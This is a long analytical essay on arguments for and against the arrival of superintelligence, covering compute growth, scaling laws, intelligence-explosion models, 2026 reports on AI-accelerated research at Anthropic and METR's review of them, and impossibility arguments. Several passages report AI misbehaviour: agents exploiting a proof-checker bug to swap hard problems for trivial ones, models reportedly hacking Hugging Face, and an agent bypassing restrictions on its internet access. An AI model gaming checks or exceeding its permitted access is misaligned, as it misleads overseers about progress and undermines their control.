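For six decades, a dollar has bought about 1.5 times more computation each year than the year before. Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the last decade. Algorithms have also improved, so that each year developers need about a third as much computation to get the same result, such as matching a well-known image-recognition program from 2012. Genewein and colleagues multiply these three rates and round down to tenfold growth a year, which would come to ten-billion-fold growth in a decade.

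They warn that the uncertainties in the three factors compound. For example, one estimate puts the algorithms factor at 6 instead of 3. That would double the yearly growth factor and multiply the ten-year total by about a thousand (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

Of the three factors, growth in investment looks least likely to last. A developer that spends $1 billion this year and multiplies its spending by 2.5 each year would be spending about $9.5 trillion after ten years, nearly a third of what the American economy now produces annually. If spending levelled off, the other two factors would still multiply effective compute by about 4.5 each year, or by more than three million over a decade. But they might slow down too, because chip factories and research on algorithms also need money.

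### What the scaling law predicts

Researchers measure a model's errors by its loss, which depends on the probability the model gave to each fragment of text that actually came next:

loss for one fragment = −ln(probability of the actual fragment)

A model that gave the actual fragment a probability of 100 percent would have a loss of zero. No model can do this for ordinary text, because writers are partly unpredictable. The part of the loss that a better model could remove is the reducible loss. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss follows a power law, with an exponent of about 0.05 for computation. Applied to the reducible loss, this gives:

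reducible loss = constant × computation^(−0.05)

Ten times more computation cuts the reducible loss by about 11 percent (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). If computation grew tenfold every year for a decade, it would increase ten billion times, and the reducible loss would fall by about 68 percent (10^(−0.5) ≈ 0.32).

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in a 2025 essay, *The Scaling Paradox*, that models improve very little for the computation added. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, halving the error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation. Ord also pointed out that a company pays to train a model once but pays for long reasoning every time the model answers a question.

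The falling price of computation partly answers this objection. If the cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues conservatively assume, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. At their estimated rate, effective compute would grow a millionfold in about six years. The next halving of the error would take another six years, so the argument depends on growth continuing for a long time.

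The estimated return also depends on how researchers fit the curve. Kaplan and colleagues didn't include a minimum loss. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind did in 2022, and their formula implies an exponent of about 0.15 for the loss above that minimum. Ten times more computation would then cut that part of the loss by about 30 percent, compared with 11 percent under Kaplan's formula. Hoffmann's team also found that earlier models were too large for the amount of data used to train them. Their own model, Chinchilla, outperformed much larger ones because it was trained on more text. The predicted gains therefore depend on having enough data as well as enough computation.

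### From better prediction to wider ability

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the minimum loss at 1.69. A predictor with that loss would typically give the next fragment of text a probability of about 18 percent (e^(−1.69) ≈ 0.18). By the same formula, Chinchilla, a 2022 model, gave it about 14 percent. If the estimate is right, even a perfect predictor of the same text would raise that probability by only about four percentage points, so the loss alone is a poor guide to what a better model could do.

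This is because loss is an average over all fragments, and predicting most of them tests intelligence very little. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, has used the example of a detective novel that ends with the culprit's name. Predicting the name may require following the whole plot. But if a model's probability for that name rises from 10 to 90 percent in a novel of 100,000 fragments, the average loss falls by only about 0.00002. A model could reduce its loss by much more by learning the author's favourite phrases.

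A small, smooth improvement can also look like a sudden new ability. If a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes the task about once in 200 attempts, while a model with 99 percent accuracy finishes it 61 percent of the time. Genewein and colleagues note that some apparent jumps in ability come from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring. They also leave open how ability depends on effective compute. When effective compute grows exponentially, ability will grow exponentially too if the two are proportional, but only at a steady rate if each equal gain in ability requires a tenfold increase in effective compute.

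Kaplan's law also covers a smaller share of training than it once did. Genewein and colleagues say that over the past year the later stages of training, which include practice on problems with checkable answers, have started to use as much computation as the first stage, or more. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects training on such problems to produce superhuman ability in areas such as formal mathematics and parts of programming, where a computer can generate and mark endless practice problems. He sees much less reason to expect it where feedback has to come from people or the physical world.

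Yann LeCun's more basic objection is that text describes too little of the world. In talks, he has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes of data through the eyes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model. He concludes that machines need to learn how the physical world behaves from sources such as video. His comparison is a good argument against relying on text alone, but developers already train many models on images and video. It also shows that bytes are a poor measure of what a system can learn, since similar amounts of data have given many language models the ability to do calculus but not to load a dishwasher, which a four-year-old can do.

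### Past the human level

Even if scaling produces an AGI, progress could stop there. Genewein and colleagues think this is unlikely, because software has advantages that grow with computation. People can copy a trained system along with everything it has learned, run it faster and give it a larger working memory. Its copies can directly share what they learn. If engineers ran millions of human-level systems at many times human speed, the group might qualify as an ASI, even if no single system was cleverer than a person.

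That depends on how well the group works together. A thousand copies of one system may all miss the same mistake, and some problems don't divide into parts. Genewein and colleagues treat these as open questions. They describe four pathways from AGI to ASI, which could operate at the same time:

- scaling up computation, models and data;
- changing to new kinds of algorithm;
- organising many AGIs into groups that can do more than their members;
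- using AI systems to improve AI research, which leads to recursive improvement.

Only scaling has a track record that forecasters can extrapolate from. Genewein and colleagues also list seven frictions, any of which might slow progress or stop it for years.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good human-written text runs out, perhaps later this decade | Simulations, practice and data that models generate |
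| Money and resources | Investment, chips and energy can't keep growing fast enough | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
| Present methods | Large neural networks may not be able to reach AGI | New methods, which AI may help to find |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| Abstraction | Models trained on human ideas may be unable to form new ones | Learning from direct contact with the world |
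| Evaluation | Nobody can test superhuman systems well or quickly enough | AI systems that help with testing |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits on AI | Competition between companies and countries |

The data and evaluation problems are closely related. Models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can get worse, but DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by learning from games against itself. The rules of those games determine who won, so the program always had a reliable signal to learn from. An AI system that writes its own training material on business strategy has no similarly reliable signal.

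Even a formal proof checker can fail. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. When they got stuck, one agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied it. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. Without those objectors, a developer who looked only at the number of solved problems would have seen what looked like rapid progress.

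Genewein and colleagues illustrate the abstraction problem with a hypothetical model trained on an enormous amount of text from before Isaac Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could arrive at general relativity, because it would lack ideas such as calculus and universal gravitation. The example suggests that present methods depend heavily on concepts people have already developed. But no scientist from that period could have reached general relativity alone either, so the example sets a very high standard for a single system.

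### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would design a better machine, which would do the same in turn. His argument doesn't depend on steady growth in computation. Good wrote that this process would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion", in a passage Marcus quotes in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*.

Good's argument that machines could design better machines does not establish that an intelligence explosion would follow. "Better" could mean one percent better, and each new machine might take longer to design than the last. If every improvement were half the size of the one before, the total would never exceed twice the first improvement. An explosion requires each generation to speed up the work enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the remaining problems.

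A simple formula shows the possibilities:

yearly growth in ability = constant × ability^p

The exponent p combines the help that better AI gives to research with the increasing difficulty of research. If ability starts at 1 and grows at an initial rate of 1 a year, the time it takes to double depends on p:

| p | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
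| 0.5 | 9.9 months | 14.1 months | 19.9 months | Slower than exponential |
| 1 | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | Exponential |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | Faster than exponential |

When p is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity after exactly one year. This is the mathematical singularity behind the popular term. No physical system can reach infinity, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow growth into an S-curve long before that point, but they don't know when the slowdown would begin.

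Early measurements may not reveal a ceiling on AI ability. If growth is exponential at first but levels off at 1,000 times today's ability, then in the simplest model, ability at ten times today's level would be growing only one percent more slowly than it would without a ceiling. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it can't yet see any flattening. That is weak evidence against a stall, since early growth would look much the same with or without a ceiling.

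In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a long period of accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim and needs much better evidence than its defenders have given. He points out that good ideas get harder to find, that a single slow step can hold back a whole process, and that physical resources run out. He adds that large increases in computing power have often produced only modest improvements in performance.

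Genewein and colleagues accept that research gets harder. They cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But if AI systems could do the research and effective compute grew tenfold a year, the same budget could run 18 times as many of them after about fifteen months. This is a good reply about the supply of researchers, but it doesn't address experiments that take a fixed time or factories that take years to build, which are the kind of bottleneck Thorstad has in mind. His argument is about acceleration, so even if he were right on every point, ASI could still arrive slowly.

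### How much AI sped up AI research in 2026

Until recently, people could only argue about recursive improvement in the abstract. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its own model, Claude, was doing. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the index's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where no human does. Claude "led" work when it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90 percent, and did nothing fully autonomously.

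A company that automates a quarter of its research doesn't necessarily make progress much faster. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share + share ÷ speed-up of that share)

If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the company would work only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35). Anthropic has run into this limit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now produces code so quickly that human review has become the slowest step.

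Anthropic's safety policy therefore sets a threshold for pace, which AI reaches when it speeds up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached that point. Anthropic then gave METR eleven weeks inside the company to examine the claim.

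In November, METR disagreed in part. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It based this partly on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the change, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

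METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On that guess, Anthropic gained an extra year of progress during the year, nearly ten months of it from AI. In informal polls, staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, but they could be compatible with its estimate, because a twelvefold speed-up on about 55 percent of the work would double the overall pace.

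Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That may be a good reason, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR's own researchers disagreed about some of it (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

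Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts that METR raised about its own estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in general ability. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look fast. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the investigation.

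Five days after METR's report, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but the declaration is partly a forecast.

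### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

An intelligence explosion requires the speed-up in research to keep growing. If a research programme became twice as fast but didn't speed up further, progress would continue at the higher rate.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by one percent. They multiply the elasticities around each feedback loop to get its strength. Suppose a 10 percent improvement in AI raises research output by 3 percent, an elasticity of 0.3, and research output improves AI with an elasticity of 0.5. The loop's strength is 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, so the original 10 percent leads to a further 1.5 percent, then about 0.2 percent, and the total settles at just under 12 percent. If the strength were above 1,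 each round would be larger than the last.

Their rough calculation in September suggested that the loops were too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though apparently getting stronger. Naam similarly estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, which would put its strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is self-sustaining.

Naam relied partly on OpenAI's published data about its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86 percent of the time. The rate fell to 80 percent for tasks of about 15 minutes, and the July results were no better than the average for the year so far. On METR's coding tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 percent success rate at a task length of about three hours. Naam admits that the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable. People may also step in to save time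 when a model would eventually have succeeded alone. Still, a gap this large is a good reason not to infer research ability directly from benchmark results.

Naam and METR may disagree partly because they had different data. His figures for OpenAI end in July, while METR's investigation ran until late October and included three unreleased models. TheZvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models can argue that progress has hardly accelerated apart from one jump. The same post reports that the estimated speed-up rose from at least 1.5 times to 1.7 and then 1.9 within a few weeks. The rise could be the beginning of an explosion, but it is weak evidence of one, because the last estimate was higher due to METR adding newer models to the calculation, and its margin of error, from 1.5 to 2.8, includes all three figures.

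Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of progress required more resources. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees, arguing that AI research resembles mathematics, in which models went from failing at basic sums to solving famous problems within about three years, and that persistence and skill could unlock many easy gains in both. But an AI researcher may need weeks on thousands of chips to find out whether an idea works for a large model, whereas a mathematician can check a proof on a laptop.

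Even fully automated AI research might not lead to general superintelligence. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes the usual inference that if each model builds a better successor, a system superior in every field will soon follow. He thinks a system can become good at solving problems only if it has a source of those problems, and that the only source is slow, expensive contact with the real world. A model confined to a data centre could keep improving on its developers' tests without learning how to run a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues allow for the same possibility by distinguishing "narrow" ability at AI research benchmarks from "broad" ability at economically valuable tasks.

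Reed's argument is strongest for work that depends on facts nobody has written down, and weaker for fields such as mathematics and software, where a machine can invent its own problems. It also bears more on how soon AI could reach superintelligence than on whether it could, because companies already use AI in workplaces and can collect the experience that Reed says a model needs.

### Two claims about inevitability

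Evidence that scaling is not enough to produce ASI may not weaken the claim that ASI will come by some route. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that was giving way to a new age of research. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, because models generalise much worse than people do. Yet he still expected a system that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, within about five to twenty years.

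Genewein and colleagues hold a similar position. They write that enlarging today's main training method won't be enough on its own, even for AGI. But developers have already added reasoning, tools and new kinds of training, and Genewein and colleagues think the method might develop fairly smoothly into one that is enough. Once AGI exists, running more copies of it might be enough for ASI. Whether this counts as scaling depends on how much developers can change the method before it becomes a different one.

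Because of this ambiguity, a defender of "scaling suffices" can unfairly credit scaling with every success of a larger model, including those that came from new algorithms. The estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year includes a factor of three for better algorithms, so anyone who uses it to predict progress is assuming that researchers will keep improving them. Without those improvements, effective compute would grow less than fourfold a year, or about half a million times in a decade instead of ten billion.

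The claim that ASI will come by some route is harder to refute than the claim that it will come through scaling, because if one method fails, others remain to try. Only an argument that rules out every route, or a decision not to build ASI, would defeat it completely. But the broader claim is little help in predicting when ASI will arrive, because there is no trend line for a method that nobody has invented.

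### The decision to carry on

Developers chose to stop some work briefly in 2026. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI paused part of its training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company suspended training meant for products for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. In September, it again paused training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported.

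On both occasions, OpenAI had the money, chips and data to continue but stopped because it judged the risk too high. Its progress in those weeks therefore depended on a choice. The delay was probably small, since ARC Prize was listing results for a new OpenAI model, GPT-6.2, by 17 November.

Calls for a longer slowdown have had less effect. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. METR was inside Anthropic at the time, collecting the evidence that the company's pace had doubled. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax", according to Ghaffary, and rejected new rules.

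Amodei may well have meant what he wrote. A company that slows down alone can lose customers and researchers to its rivals without making the world much safer, so each company may prefer that everyone slow down but keep going as long as the others do. Anthropic has called for a global mechanism that would let developers verify that the others have paused. Genewein and colleagues think that competition between companies and countries might override any slowdown, and that coordinated international rules may be unrealistic.

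People sometimes choose not to do things they could do. Scientists in China cloned monkeys in 2018, and nobody is known to have cloned a human. But human cloning offers little profit and no military advantage, while a company or government might expect both from ASI. Marcus thinks people could still switch AI systems off if they wanted to, and that greed is the main reason they don't. If he is right, the last claim in the argument for inevitability is a prediction about what companies and governments will choose to do, and more computation can't make it certain. A developer that believes its rivals will never stop has less reason to stop, so belief in inevitability could make ASI more likely.

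## Is superintelligence impossible?

If ASI is impossible, nobody has to decide whether to stop building it. To show that it is impossible, an argument must rule out every route to ASI, and many well-known objections address only one. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) argues that present neural networks can't become AGI at any size because they lack the right internal structure, but it then outlines what a machine with real intelligence would need. This argument supports looking for a new design rather than giving up on ASI.

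More general arguments against superintelligence appeal to mathematics, the limits of scientific models, the physics and cost of computing, or the meaning of "intelligence". The human brain is a quick check on all of them. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts and obeys the laws of physics, so any argument that would also rule out brains must be wrong. Brains don't show that anything can be more intelligent than a person, but anyone who accepts that matter can produce human intelligence needs a reason to claim that it can't produce more.

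### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel found a limit on every set of formal rules for proving statements about whole numbers. For any such set of rules, F, he showed how to construct a statement, G, that is true exactly when F can't prove it. If F is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its opposite, then F can't prove G, so G is true.

The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in books published in 1989 and 1994, used this result to argue against thinking machines. A computer that proves theorems follows some set of rules F, so it can't prove its own G. A mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. Since this holds for any computer, they concluded that no computer can match the mathematician's mind.

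The argument's weak point is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, which a computer can also prove. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must know that F is consistent. Most mathematicians are confident that the ordinary rules of arithmetic are consistent, but a set of rules that matched a whole human mind would be far too complicated to check. People are also bad at noticing their own contradictions. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms before Bertrand Russell pointed out in a 1902 letter that they led to a contradiction.

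People face a similar limit. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley proposed a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself, and nobody would conclude from this that everyone else is more intelligent than Lucas.

Penrose recognised that his argument would also rule out brains if they worked like computers, so he proposed that neurons use quantum effects that no computer can imitate. There is little evidence for this. Even if he were right, engineers might still build a machine that used the same effects. His argument would exclude only an ASI that was an ordinary program, and only under a definition as strict as Good's, which requires the machine to outperform humans at every intellectual activity. Under Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority only in "virtually all" domains,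 a machine could fail to recognise that its own Gödel statement is true and still qualify.

If the results in the hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 hold up, original mathematics doesn't generally require an insight that computers lack. This doesn't refute Lucas and Penrose, who can reply that each proof fits within some set of formal rules.

### A proof that learning takes too long

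In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that thinking may be a form of computation, and so that a human-level machine is possible in principle. But they claim to prove mathematically that building one by training it on data would take an impossibly long time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has flawless records of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. She has to produce a program, no larger than her computer's memory allows, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance would:

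required success rate = (human-like behaviours ÷ possible behaviours) + a small margin

If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, a program that picks at random succeeds 1 percent of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program has to do only a little better. Van Rooij and colleagues made her task this easy so that if she can't succeed, real engineers can't either.

Their proof connects her task to a puzzle that computer scientists already knew to be hard. The solver gets examples, each a string of ones and zeros with a yes-or-no answer. Either some small program predicts every answer, or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the solver must find out which. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, the solver could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. A program that beat chance would show that the first case holds,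 and repeated failure would indicate the second. This would solve the puzzle quickly. Since the puzzle has no fast solution, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr. Ingenia has no fast method.

"Fast" here refers to how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. If the time grows too steeply, the problem is intractable. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second 40 trillion years. Strictly, the proof shows that the learning problem is "NP-hard", meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Almost all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

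### The worst case and the real one

A problem is intractable when every method is slow in the worst case, but many individual cases can still be easy. Suppose a host has to put each guest in one of two rooms, and every rule concerns at most two guests, such as "Ann and Bob can't both be in the garden room". A computer can quickly work out whether any arrangement obeys all the rules, even for thousands of guests. If rules can concern three guests at once, the problem becomes NP-hard, but the cases where every rule concerns at most two guests are still easy.

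The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy made this objection within months, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). He points out that van Rooij and colleagues describe Dr. Ingenia's data as human behaviour, but their proof requires her method to work on any data that a computer can generate quickly. Human behaviour has a lot of structure, so a method could learn it well and still fail on artificial puzzles. A record of people playing chess, for example, contains almost nothing but legal moves.

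He tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for the photos in ImageNet", a collection researchers use to train image-recognition programs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no computer could learn to label these photos, but a neural network did so well in 2012. It would also show that a computer can't learn to tell dark photos from bright ones.

That network succeeded partly because of its inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favor some rules over others. Its design was based on the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a photo. No bias suits all possible data, but a method only needs a bias that suits the data it will be used on. Children learn their parents' language from a limited number of examples, presumably because they have a suitable bias too.

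Guerzhoy considers whether someone could repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. For instance, people can encrypt messages with pencil and paper, and no method could predict the result without the secret key. But another person couldn't predict it either, so this failure wouldn't put machines below people. He claims only that nobody has proved a machine can't learn human behaviour, not that he has shown it can.

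Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing AI systems fall short of the low standard they set and are "wrong in exponentially many situations". That is plainly false for at least one kind of human behaviour, writing. Chinchilla typically gave the next fragment of human text a probability of about 14 percent, while a random choice among 30,000 fragments would be right 0.003 percent of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that their theorem concerns situations of ever-growing length, which no finite test can settle. They were more successful in predicting that careful tests would reveal differences between AI systems and people. On the ConceptARC puzzles, for example, models got right answers using the wrong rules.

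Even a repaired proof would not rule out ASI under most definitions, because Dr. Ingenia's task is to imitate people. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go without any records of human play. A program that chose better moves than any person would score badly on her test.

### Systems that nobody can model

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible, which would rule out ASI as well. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument and answer their critics. It has three premises:

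- Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings.
- Mathematics can describe such a system only partially and approximately.
- A computer can run only mathematical models.

They conclude that no computer can reproduce human intelligence, however fast it is.

To explain why complex systems resist mathematics, they use the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances:

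average over many players = (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05 per round

typical single player = √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95 per round

If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, but the typical player has about 50 cents. Someone who studied only the average would badly misjudge the typical player's result.

But a schoolchild can model this gamble exactly, so being non-ergodic doesn't put a process beyond mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is much simpler than the systems they have in mind. Their case depends more on the claim that life keeps producing situations unlike any in the past. A program that makes few errors on its training data is mathematically guaranteed to make few errors later only if the later data come from the same source. They argue that this condition never holds for human life.

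Landgrebe and Smith are right that a machine has no guarantee of coping with new situations, but people have none either, and a machine can succeed without one. It also doesn't need a complete model of people to outperform them. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any accountant, and its designers didn't have to understand the accountant's brain. The designers of large neural networks don't even write down the rules the networks use. Landgrebe and Smith fairly call these networks partial models, but they don't show that a partial model must always do worse than a person, who also has only a partial understanding of the world.

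Landgrebe and Smith's answer to a physicist's objection has the same weakness. David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that nobody could measure the starting state of the brain's roughly 10²⁶ particles, and they are surely right. They add that even an exact simulation would follow only one course of events and couldn't predict an open environment. But a person can't predict one either, and an exact simulation of Einstein's brain, with suitable senses, would be as intelligent as Einstein.

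Their own account of the brain raises another problem. They are strict materialists who think the brain can respond well to unpredictable events without preparation. On their view, then, at least one physical system can do this, although nobody has a mathematical model of how. To rule out machines, they would have to show that brains have a physical property no artificial device could have, and their general points about complex systems don't identify one.

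There is already evidence on some of their predictions. In 2021 they argued that AI models can't emulate human dialogue, with its shifting contexts and intentions. In Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute Turing tests, interrogators judged GPT-5 with a persona to be the human in 59 percent of games. That result counts against their claim about short chats with strangers, but not about friendships or long negotiations.

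Landgrebe and Smith now predict that machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material". A token is a fragment of text. Taken literally, the prediction is wrong, because models handle new sequences every day. Sentences can be worded in far too many ways for any training data to contain them all. The prediction is more interesting if it means unfamiliar kinds of situations. But a month before Landgrebe and Smith published their paper, GPT-6 Astra finished private ARC-AGI-3 games whose rules it had to discover. The paper doesn't discuss that result.

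The paper concentrates on flawed benchmarks instead. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Some models scored too high because they could recite published solutions from memory, but some of the faulty tests also lowered scores by rejecting correct answers. Landgrebe and Smith admit that bad benchmarks only weaken the evidence against their thesis and can't prove it.

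### The limits of chips

Tim Dettmers, who works on efficient AI at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks debates about superintelligence ignore hardware. Dettmers (2025) argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that "computation is physical". A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can use them, and a larger memory takes up more space, so its contents are further away on average. Smaller transistors have made arithmetic much more efficient but have helped much less with moving data. Chip designers could easily add more arithmetic units, but these would sit idle until data arrived from memory.

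He adds the economic premise that steady progress in any field requires exponentially growing resources. For example, each equal step in ability might need ten times as much computation as the last. If better chips make computation ten times cheaper between steps, each step costs the same. If chips stop improving after a first step that costs $1 billion, the next three cost $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion.

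Dettmers thinks this has begun. In his view, graphics processors (the chips that run most AI) reached their peak performance for their cost around 2018. Later gains came from one-time improvements, such as storing numbers less precisely, in 16 bits, then 8, then 4. He expected the remaining gains from arranging chips better in racks to run out in 2026 or 2027, and gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years". He argues that a superintelligence couldn't escape these limits because there is little left for it to improve.

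Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego, and the AI computing company Together AI, published a reply a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case that developers waste most of their hardware. Large training runs often use only about 20 percent of the chips' arithmetic capacity, and answering users' questions often uses less than 10 percent. He also notes that models lag behind hardware, since developers trained the models of 2025 on older chips and hadn't yet used the largest new clusters.

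This reply shows that progress needn't have stopped in 2025, but not that it can continue for long. Raising utilisation from 20 to 100 percent would multiply useful computation by five, but only once. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, a fivefold increase takes about eight months.

Their estimate also limits how much Dettmers can conclude from chips alone, because cheaper hardware is the smallest of its three factors. If hardware stopped improving, higher spending and better algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 7.5 a year until the money ran short. His argument therefore also depends on his claim that algorithms are nearly exhausted. He calls the transformer, the design behind most language models, "close to physically optimal". That may be true of how it moves data through a chip, but it doesn't show that a transformer learns as much as possible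 from each example.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note that predates Dettmers's essay, puts the ultimate limits very far away. One calculation starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit of information in an ordinary computer. At this limit, a joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. If each arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, a chip could perform 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ for chips at the time of writing. Chips could therefore become about three million times more efficient, though Forethought expects only about a 200-fold gain from the present kind of chip.

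Its estimate for software is larger and much less certain. It starts from a figure of about 10²⁴ operations for a human lifetime of learning and a guess that a future model would use 10²⁹ to reach a similar level, which leaves room for a 100,000-fold improvement. Allowing for inefficiencies in human education and brains raises the estimate to a trillionfold. Each step is a guess, and a physical limit doesn't show how close engineers can get to it at a price anyone would pay.

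Dettmers argues that human intelligence has reached its physical limit because a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food to support a larger brain as well as her own. Even if he is right, computers don't depend on human digestion. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. It may use that power far less efficiently, but Dettmers gives no calculation that places the limit for machines near the limit for people.

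His conclusion depends partly on his definitions. His AGI must do physical work, including jobs for which training data are expensive to collect, while the Future of Life Institute's petition covers only cognitive tasks. By superintelligence he means a system that improves itself in a runaway process. Diminishing returns are a serious objection to that process, as Thorstad also argued, but even without runaway self-improvement, a machine could outperform every expert after decades of slow and expensive work.

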